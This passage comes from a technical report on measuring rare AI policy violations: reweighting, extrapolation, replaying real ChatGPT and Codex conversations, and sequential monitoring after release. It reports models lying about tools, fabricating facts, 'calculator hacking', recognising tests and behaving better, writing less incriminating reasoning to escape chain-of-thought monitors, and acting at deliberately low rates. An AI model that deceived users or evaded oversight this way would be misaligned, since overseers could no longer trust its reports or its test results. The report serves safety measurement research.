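Actual savings are much smaller. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, for example using 500 answers to estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000. Real proposal models make some violations much more common than others, so the weights vary widely. Small per-token differences also compound over a long answer. A 200-token answer has a weight of 52 if the ratio is 1.02 for every token, but 0.018 if the ratio is 0.98.

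The comparison can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, because the reference values came from 10,000 directly sampled answers per prompt. One violation in 10,000 answers gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000 for the violation rate. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked those by direct sampling.

Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in response to harmless but leading questions. Reweighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

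### How rewording changes the risk

Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could test how much the exact wording of a prompt matters. They had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the refusals. The estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's risk was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

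These are the highest of 25 estimates, so chance may have inflated them somewhat, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produce harmful answers after fewer tries. If all 26 wordings of the xenophobia question were equally common, that rewording alone would bring Phi-4's average risk to at least 0.7%, thousands of times the risk of the original wording. A developer who measures only one wording, however precisely, could therefore miss nearly all of a question's risk and fail to notice when an update changes the risk of other wordings.

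### Violations that the proposal misses

The uneven proposal in the table produces about as many violations as the even one, but almost all of them are of kind A. In 95% of runs, the 500 answers contain no violation of kind B, and the estimate is about 0.8 per 10,000, a fifth too low. In most of the other runs, one violation of kind B appears and adds 0.2 / 500, which raises the estimate to 4.8 per 10,000. The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but too low in most of them.

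The error is more serious when comparing versions. Suppose an update raises the probability of B from 0.2 to 4.2 per 10,000 and leaves A unchanged, so the total risk rises from 1 to 5 per 10,000. With the uneven proposal, the estimate would still be about 0.8 per 10,000 for both versions in 95% of runs. As with enriched samples, the effective sample size would not reveal the problem.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why a larger number of violations doesn't rule out this problem. The violations with the largest weights are those the proposal model rarely produces, so they are the least likely to appear in the sample. The observed weights therefore look most reassuring when these violations are missing.

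Violations from another source, such as user reports, can reveal the gap. Testers can compute the weight of each reported answer without sampling it. In the example, a reported violation of kind B would have a thousand times the weight of the violations in the sample. As another safeguard, testers can sample answers directly from the new version when the suspected rise isn't too small. If the new version's risk were 5 per 10,000, then 6,000 direct answers to the prompt would include at least one violation 95% of the time.

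### Training the proposal in rounds

Yang and colleagues train the proposal model over many rounds. Each round makes the target event more common, while a penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model. The method adjusts the penalty's strength according to how much the importance weights vary. After training, testers draw fresh answers from the proposal and reweight them as before.

Most of their tests estimated the probability that a particular token would appear somewhere in the output of GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2, two fairly small language models. They could calculate accurate reference probabilities for such events, down to 1 in a billion. They required 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs, their method needed about 1,100 samples per estimate, compared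 with 92 million for direct sampling. Counting the training of the proposal, it was still about 950 times as efficient as direct sampling.

For more common events, the training takes more compute than it saves. The table shows results for events in which three given words appear in a given order within ten tokens. An efficiency below 1 means direct sampling takes less compute.

| Probability of the event | Direct samples needed | Samples from the trained proposal | Efficiency including training |
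|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 per 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| 1.0 per 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 3.0 per 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 5.8 per million | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 1.3 per million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

By the rule of three, direct sampling meets the factor-of-ten standard once the expected number of violations reaches three. At the running example's violation rates of 1 to 5 per 1,000, direct sampling takes much less compute than training a proposal.

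The method also needs a training signal that shows whether the proposal is getting closer to producing the event. For a single token, this signal is the token's probability. For a violation such as a destructive action by a coding agent, Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability of a necessary condition, such as issuing a delete command. If the signal covers only some of the ways a violation can happen, the proposal will tend to undersample the rest, and the penalty can't correct this.

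### Copying promising partial answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) describes a method that samples from the tested model itself, without a proposal model. The method starts many answers, pauses them at regular intervals, and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in a violation. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones so that each group has the same number. To keep the estimate unbiased, it divides each group's total weight equally among its answers. For example, if two unfinished answers with a combined weight of 0.002 become 100 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.00002. The estimated risk is the total weight of the answers that end in a violation.

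This estimate is correct on average no matter how the method groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it very noisy. For a story prompt that led a small model to toxic text about once in 80,000 tries, the best grouping was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. That grouping used the model's activations early in the story and a toxicity score later on. Using the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of the estimates was larger than the probability being estimated.

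Liu and colleagues also tested the reweighting method of Angell and colleagues on this prompt, and its estimates varied more than those of direct sampling would have. The test covered only one prompt and a very small model, but it suggests that savings of 10 to 20 times are not guaranteed.

On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates from copying were closer to the reference values than those from reweighting. However, for two of the three published risks, 2.6% and 3.8%, the copying estimates varied at least as much as estimates from directly sampling the same number of answers would have. Copying looked clearly more precise only for the third risk, 0.25%. Each result comes from just five runs.

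An advantage of copying is that the old sample still gives an unbiased estimate if the developer later broadens the definition of a violation, because every answer comes from the tested model. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling. Estimates from existing proposal samples were then about 60% too low, while estimates from copying with mixed groupings were within about 2% of the reference value.

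### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

A method from May 2026 blends the tested model with a less safe variant and extrapolates. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a *logit*. Logit extrapolation mixes the scores of the two models:

mixed score = α × tested model's score + (1 − α) × less safe variant's score.

The testers measure the violation rate at several values of α where violations are still common enough to sample directly. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate and extend it to α = 1, which is the tested model. If the rates are 10%, 1% and 0.1% at α = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the estimate for the tested model is 0.01%.

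A trial with Qwen 3 4B used harmful prompts that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The goal was to distinguish prompts that would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000 tries from those that would get none. Extrapolation did this better than reweighting, and as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. Sorting prompts by risk in this way is easier than estimating each prompt's risk accurately enough to detect a change.

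Theory does not guarantee that the line stays straight. The method also fails if the two models violate values in different ways. If the less safe variant produces only violations of kind A, the line can be used to estimate only the risk of A, and it won't show that an update has made B more common.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A test set contains far fewer prompts than a deployed model will receive, so some prompts in deployment will probably be riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how risky the worst of these prompts will be. They use *extreme value theory*, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows.

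They first convert each prompt-level risk p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is close to a straight line for high scores. If a is the slope of this line and b its intercept, the score that one prompt in n exceeds is

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a,

and the corresponding risk is e^(−e^(−Q(n))). The slope a is negative, so the risk rises with n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set.

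Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a violation probability p above 6 per million, and one in 1,000 has p above 340 per million. The values of −ln p at these thresholds are about 12 and 8, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. Extending this pattern gives a forecast of 0.5% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 2.9% for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in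 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all test prompts.

In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checked for key words that suggest useful instructions. The typical error was only a factor of 1.5, but these risks were large enough to measure by direct sampling. Their forecasts of whether the highest risk would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

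Angell and colleagues have since replaced the fixed sentence with reweighted estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded prompts to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easier test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and contained rewordings of the same requests.

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Users who learn from failed attempts or start using a model for new tasks would break that assumption.

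### Comparing two versions

A developer comparing two versions of a model needs to estimate the violation probability of each, and errors in both estimates affect their ratio. To detect a fivefold rise with 80% power, each estimate has to be within a factor of about 2.2 of the truth 95% of the time, if the errors are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale. With two estimates that just meet the factor-of-ten standard of Yang and colleagues, the developer would detect the rise only about 16% of the time. Two such estimates of the same version could differ by a factor of 20.

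Reweighting can reduce this noise. The developer can draw one set of answers from a proposal model and weight it twice, once with the old version's probabilities and once with the new version's. With the even proposal in the toy example, the same 500 answers give estimates of 1 and 5 per 10,000. The judge also labels each answer only once, so its errors can't depend on which version wrote the answer. Those errors can still ruin both estimates. A refusal has a weight of about 1.7, so if the judge mistakes just one for a violation, the estimated risk rises by 33 per 10,000. People should therefore check every flagged answer that has a large weight.

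Sharing a proposal works only if it covers the violations of both versions. A proposal built from the old version may hardly ever produce a kind of violation that the update introduced. The developer can build one proposal from each version and draw half the answers from each, using the average of the two proposals' probabilities as q(x). But both proposals could still miss the same kind of violation.

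Forecasts of the highest risk are even noisier than the estimates they use. In the example above, the highest risk among 10,000 prompts would fall between 0.15% and 4.2% in 90% of samples, even though the model and the prompt distribution stay the same. Testing both versions of the model on the same prompts removes some of this variation.

Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to predict which of two AI models, rather than two versions of one model, would write the most dangerous prompt for a given amount of computing. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100. Such forecasts probably could not reliably detect a fivefold rise in risk.

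Developers also need many different prompts, even when they can estimate the risk of each one precisely. If 1 prompt in 100 produces a violation half the time and the rest never do, a developer who knew the exact risk of each of 500 sampled prompts would still estimate the violation rate with a standard error of about 45% of that rate.

Most of these methods also require access to the model's token probabilities or activations. Developers have this for their own models, but outside testers usually don't. Forecasting can work with answers alone if testers sample each prompt many times. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend reweighting to reasoning models and longer conversations. But each added token or turn multiplies the weight by another ratio, so the estimates may become less stable.

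These methods are most useful for a fixed list of prompts on which even one violation in a million answers would be serious. If the estimated risk rises on many of these prompts and people confirm the violations, the developer has good reason to investigate before release. An unchanged estimate is weaker evidence that the risk has stayed the same, because the new version may violate in a way that the proposal distribution rarely produces.

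## Replaying real conversations to forecast a new version's rate

Before releasing an update to a model already in use, a developer can have the new version answer a random sample of past user requests and measure how often it commits violations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this *deployment simulation*. They used it to forecast violation rates for several new ChatGPT models and compared the forecasts with the rates after release.

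### How the simulation works

The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old version. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and the new version writes the next reply. An automated audit then searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Next, an AI judge checks every reply for each known kind of violation, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the developer runs the same judge with the same instructions on real traffic to check the forecast.

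The sample has the same mix of requests as recent real use, so the developer doesn't need importance weights. In the running example, replaying 200,000 conversations would produce about 200 violations from the old version and 1,000 from the new one. With counts that large, the measured rate ratio would be between 4.3 and 5.8 about 95% of the time.

In the simulation, the new version writes only one reply per conversation. The old version wrote all the earlier replies, and no user responds to the new reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

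Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used GPT-5 as the judge to flag 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out business customers and conversations with attached files. The measured rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

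### How much real rates change

The table shows the rates the judge measured in real use for seven of the categories, per 100,000 assistant turns. In the running example, the rate rises from 100 to 500 per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
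| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |

An ordinary release can substantially change the rate of a rare violation. Williams and colleagues list 27 changes in violation rates, covering nine categories of forbidden content and three new releases. In 8 of them, the rate at least doubled or at least halved. Only the rate for extremism changed by more than a factor of five, and extremism was so rare that its measured rate depended on a handful of violations.

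The rise in hate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is more certain. If each rate comes from 200,000 turns, the judge flagged about 23 replies by GPT-5 and 76 by GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 accounts for 77% of these 99 flags, and its rate is 3.3 times as high. Converting the Clopper-Pearson interval for that share gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 5.5 for the rate ratio. This interval is approximate because the number of turns behind each rate is uncertain. The extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000 can't come from 200,000 turns, since a single violation would make it 0.5. At least some of the rates must therefore come from larger samples, and if the hate rates do, the interval would be narrower.

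The interval also doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 acceptable replies would add 10 false positives per 100,000 turns, nearly as many as all the hate flags for GPT-5. Checking the forecasts against the rates measured after release doesn't reveal this problem, because the same judge produces both. If false positives inflate both equally, the forecast will look accurate.

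### Forecasting the direction of a change

OpenAI could also compare versions before release using a set of prompts from real use that had caused earlier models to fail. Williams and colleagues checked which method better predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. Of the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 and the prompt set for 7. The simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted that the rate would fall by a third, but the rate rose by two-thirds.

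The advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. The simulation was right and the prompts wrong in five cases, three of which involved extremism. No version produced any extremist content on the prompt set, so the set predicted no change, which counted as a mistake. The simulation's forecasts for extremism were based on very few violations. If each simulation covered about 200,000 turns, the three correct forecasts each came from a difference of a single violation, such as two instead of one.

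For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than a coin toss. The simulation got 8 right and the prompts 9.

The simulation also tended to underestimate rises. It forecast that the rate of hate would rise by a factor of 1.7 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but it rose by a factor of 3.3. For harassment, the forecast was a factor of 1.4 and the actual factor was 2.2. The simulation underestimated every rise by a factor of at least 1.5. Part of this is a selection effect, since picking the largest measured changes favours those that chance has exaggerated. Still, when the simulation forecasts a modest rise, the real one may be larger.

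### The comparison with assuming no change

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts across three releases. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large.

Assuming that every rate stays the same works about as well as replaying conversations. For GPT-5.4, the median error over the 20 categories was about 1.5 with either method. The table shows some of the forecasts, per 100,000 turns.

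| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, a change similar in scale to the running example, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common.

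Before they looked at the actual rates, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast p by how surprising it made the result of K violations in N turns:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N.

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, and the hypothesis test gave a p-value of 0.66. The average depends heavily on common violations. Excluding the category for fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average, while excluding the one for lying about tools would have left its average worse by a much larger margin.

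The simulation did better than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This difference is partly inevitable, because assuming no change is bound to do badly when the change is large. A developer also doesn't know in advance which rates will change. But the simulation gave several correct warnings, and a developer who assumes no change would never get one.

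### Corrections after the results were known

Williams and colleagues registered a second hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast rates better than the failed prompts would. To turn results on those prompts into rates, they fitted a line for each category to data from the three earlier versions and extended it to GPT-5.4. The simulation scored better in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 4.7%.

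They had changed the analysis twice by then. The table shows the p-values at each stage.

| Stage | Simulation against no change | Simulation against failed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 64% | 13% |
| 20 April, after improving the simulation | 20% | 0.6% |
| Final, after correcting two errors | 66% | 4.7% |

The team made the April forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but didn't look at its actual rates until the next day. After seeing the results, the team corrected two final errors, both of which had favoured the simulation. One was a programming error that had made the failed prompts look worse than they were. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which the team had entered as 74 instead of 267.7 per 100,000.

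Correcting them was right, and it made the results less favorable. But it also means the 4.7% did not come from a test fixed in advance, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as confirmation. The only forecasts they made entirely before release were not significantly better than either alternative.

### Why calculator hacking was underestimated 21 times

*Calculator hacking*, first seen in GPT-5.1, is passing off browser calculations as web searches. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. In the running example, if the new version's true rate were 5 per 1,000, an error of this size would produce a forecast of 0.24 per 1,000, and the update would seem to have made violations four times rarer.

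A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users of the new version have different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from GPT-5.2's users and one from its own. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / actual rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / actual rate).

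The first ratio shows the effect of the change in conversations, because the model and the simulated environment are the same in both simulations. The second shows the effect of the environment, because it compares the same model on the same kind of conversations in simulated and real use. The two errors can offset each other, so a forecast can be right by luck if one error doubles it and the other halves it.

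The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their simulation ran the model through different software from the real ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search repeated weeks later may return different pages.

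The error from changes in users' conversations may be harder to reduce. GPT-5.4's users probably behaved much like GPT-5.2's, but a release with major new abilities could change what people ask for. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after such a release.

### Comparing two simulations

Before release, a developer can measure the environment's error by replaying the old version on its own conversations and comparing its simulated rate with its known rate. They can then compare the new version's simulated rate with the old version's simulated rate instead of the old version's actual rate. If the environment distorts both simulated rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels in their ratio. As with a judge's errors, it doesn't cancel when the distortion depends on the version.

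For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed conversations from GPT-5.5 with both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5's simulated rates typically differed from its actual rates by a factor of only 1.2, and OpenAI considers most of the larger gaps consistent with chance. Two changes were significant under Fisher's two-sided test. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

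OpenAI used a 10% significance level for each category and did not correct for testing several categories. Ten such tests would produce up to one significant result on average even if nothing had changed. This approach may be reasonable for a warning system, where missing a rise is worse than investigating unnecessarily, but either of the two changes could be a false alarm.

Forecasts from different system cards are not comparable. In April, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would produce about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, but called the method experimental and said its biases were sometimes significant. In July, OpenAI forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference in harassment between the two versions. Most of the apparent sixfold drop therefore probably comes from changes in the simulation or the judging. Because of such changes, OpenAI could not fairly check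 its April forecasts against GPT-5.5's actual rates, which is the last step of the method.

### Rates that change between releases

Violation rates also change while the same version is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each release and found that the median category varied more within a release than from one release to the next. The change between releases was larger than the variation within a release only for the categories that moved most.

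Some of this weekly variation may be chance. If 200,000 conversations were spread evenly over the seven weeks of data for GPT-5.2, a category with 10 violations per 100,000 turns would produce about three a week, and a count that small can easily double or halve from one week to the next. OpenAI also changed the model's standing instructions and other settings during each release, so not all the remaining variation comes from users.

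The finding makes simple before-and-after comparisons unreliable, so both versions should answer the same conversations. For forecasting, Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, since these are probably the most similar to conversations after release. Their own samples were spread over a longer period.

### Why recognisable tests mislead

Models are also less likely to recognize a replayed real conversation as a test than a specially written one. Models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and may behave better as a result. OpenAI researchers report that this awareness has already affected the results of some tests of models' values.

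Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share a of cases. Then

measured violation rate = (1 − a) × real violation rate.

If the old version recognises half of the test prompts and the new version recognises 90% of them, a real rate of 1 per 1,000 in the old version and 5 per 1,000 in the new one will both appear as 0.5 per 1,000, so the test would show no change, however many prompts it had.

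Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a conversation came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its values, and for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how people would grade or oversee the model. The table compares real and replayed conversations with two groups of written tests, one for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and one for cheating on tasks.

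| | Real use | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | Cheating tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of values | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% | 76% |

Ordinary tests of ability were almost as easy to recognise. In each of four such tests, the other copies classified at least 98.9% of the examples as tests. Their reasoning mostly cited the format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations they misclassified as tests came mainly from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

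Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, and neither proves that the model will change its behaviour. The similar figures for real and replayed conversations show only that GPT-5.2 rarely noticed a difference. A more capable model might notice smaller clues, so developers would have to repeat these measurements for each new version.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

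Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots. In one task, an agent may take hundreds of actions, such as editing files or running programs, and each result affects what it does next. Letting an unreleased model repeat this work on real systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another AI model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issued a command, the simulator made up a plausible response. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They tested the approach on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

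They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this environment, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use, which is more direct evidence that the simulation works.

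The forecasts for GPT-5.5 suggested slightly more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. OpenAI reports that, on a severity scale from 0 to 4, both versions reached level 3 in about 0.01% of cases and neither reached level 4. When OpenAI's judge rated 21 real examples that people had rated at level 3, it gave level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. It did so only 69% of the time on 63 borderline examples, so the measured rate of serious misbehaviour depends partly on how the judge rates borderline cases.

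In the later simulation where GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there, so some of the drop could come from the judge missing a larger share of Astra's violations. A real improvement is still likely, because OpenAI saw Astra evade such monitoring mainly in tests that told it to, and Astra also behaved better than Sol in tests that looked at actions, though the exact size of the improvement is less certain.

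### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had newer models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given violation 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough to decide whether a particular update is safe.

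Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report the forecast errors more fully, for five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. This is accurate enough to tell common violations from very rare ones, but an error of that size could easily hide a fivefold rise. Replaying WildChat conversations did elicit calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the models that wrote the original conversations did not do this.

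Six kinds of misbehaviour typical of agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, had forecast errors about 37 times as large as the other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so the sample offered few opportunities for such behaviour.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a judge that sees only the answer can't easily tell whether the reasoning expressed doubt.

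Public conversations make it possible to compare models from different companies on the same requests. Sheahan and Carroll collected answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four companies. Eleven of these models had also taken Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misbehaviour, and the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. They caution that both methods may mainly measure common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare and serious ones that Petri is designed to find. They also note that their judge, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

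### Failures too rare to replay

A replay can reveal only violations that occur in the sampled conversations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. A developer would need to replay about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a simulation of 200,000 replies would find no violations 37% of the time. Detecting a fivefold rise from that rate would take about 620,000 replies from each version. A low rate in testing could also be deliberate, because *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* found that some current models can take an action at a chosen, very low rate when told to.

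Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and reweighting the results to match real use, which would make rarer failures measurable. This would still miss failures that depend on a new ability. If an update lets a chatbot send emails for the first time, the old conversations contain no requests to send one, so replaying more of them would not show how often the new version sends an email it shouldn't.

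## Watching the rate after release

A replay can't show how people will use the new version, so developers also have to look for violations in real traffic after release. Suppose a developer knows that the old rate was 1 per 1,000 and checks a random sample of interactions every day. The developer wants an alarm soon after the rate rises, and few false alarms.

### Why a daily test eventually raises a false alarm

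The earlier test of 1,100 answers, which raises an alarm at four or more violations, has a false alarm rate of 2.6%. If the developer repeats it every day on 1,100 fresh interactions and the rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm within n days is

1 − (1 − 0.0257)^n.

That is 54% after 30 days, 90% after 90 days and more than 99.9% after a year.

Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each day's data separately, only slows the rise in the chance of a false alarm. Under the normal approximation, a two-sided 5% test on the accumulated data has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm within five equally spaced looks, 19% within 10, 37% within 100 and 53% within 1,000. The chance approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

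Li measured error on anchor items, which reveal changes in a judge. It is common to run a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window after every new observation. On streams in which nothing changed, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time with chatbot answers and 67% of the time with summaries. A test designed for continuous checking raised one 3% of the time.

### A running likelihood ratio

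The likelihood ratio that measures the weight of a clean result can also serve as a running score. After each checked interaction, the developer multiplies it by the probability of that outcome at 5 violations per 1,000, divided by its probability at 1 per 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the multiplications become additions:

violation: ln(0.005/0.001) = +1.609

clean interaction: ln(0.995/0.999) = −0.00401

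One violation therefore cancels out about 401 clean interactions. If the rate has already risen to 5 per 1,000, the average gain per interaction is

0.005 × 1.609 − 0.995 × 0.00401 = 0.00406.

The estimated average wait for an alarm at a likelihood ratio of 20, or 3.00 on the log scale, is then 3.00 / 0.00406 = 740 interactions. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves that this formula gives the main part of the waiting time. The true average here is about 890, because the violation that triggers the alarm usually raises the ratio well above 20.

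If the rate hasn't changed, the score falls by 0.0024 per interaction on average, and the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the developer keeps watching. In this example, that chance is about 3%.

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald added a lower limit at which the test stops and accepts the old rate. For a false alarm rate α and a chance β of missing a real rise, Wald's limits are approximately

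upper limit = (1 − β) / α, lower limit = β / (1 − α).

With α = 5% and β = 20%, the limits are 16 and 0.21. Two violations within the first 113 interactions trigger an alarm, and 389 clean interactions in a row end the test in favour of the old rate. The test takes about 590 interactions on average, whichever rate is true. Its actual false alarm rate is 3% and its power is 80%. The fixed test needs 1,100 interactions for about the same error rates.

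Wald's test can mislead if the rise is smaller than the one it is designed to detect. In the running example, the score tends to go up only when the true rate is above about 2.5 per 1,000. If the rate has doubled to 2 per 1,000, the test will usually indicate that nothing has changed.

*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes a case of this weakness. Researchers monitored a new childhood vaccine with two of Wald's tests, one for a doubled risk and one for a 20% increase. Only the test for a doubled risk signalled a problem.

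### CUSUM charts

Wald's test also assumes that the rate was either high or low from the start. If the rate rises only after 10,000 interactions, the running score will have fallen to about −24 by then, and it will take another 6,700 interactions to reach 3.00.

The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + 1.609 for a violation or − 0.00401 for a clean interaction).

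The chart raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen limit. The table works through a short sequence with a limit of 5.

| Clean interactions before the violation | Score just before it | Score just after it |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | 1.61 |
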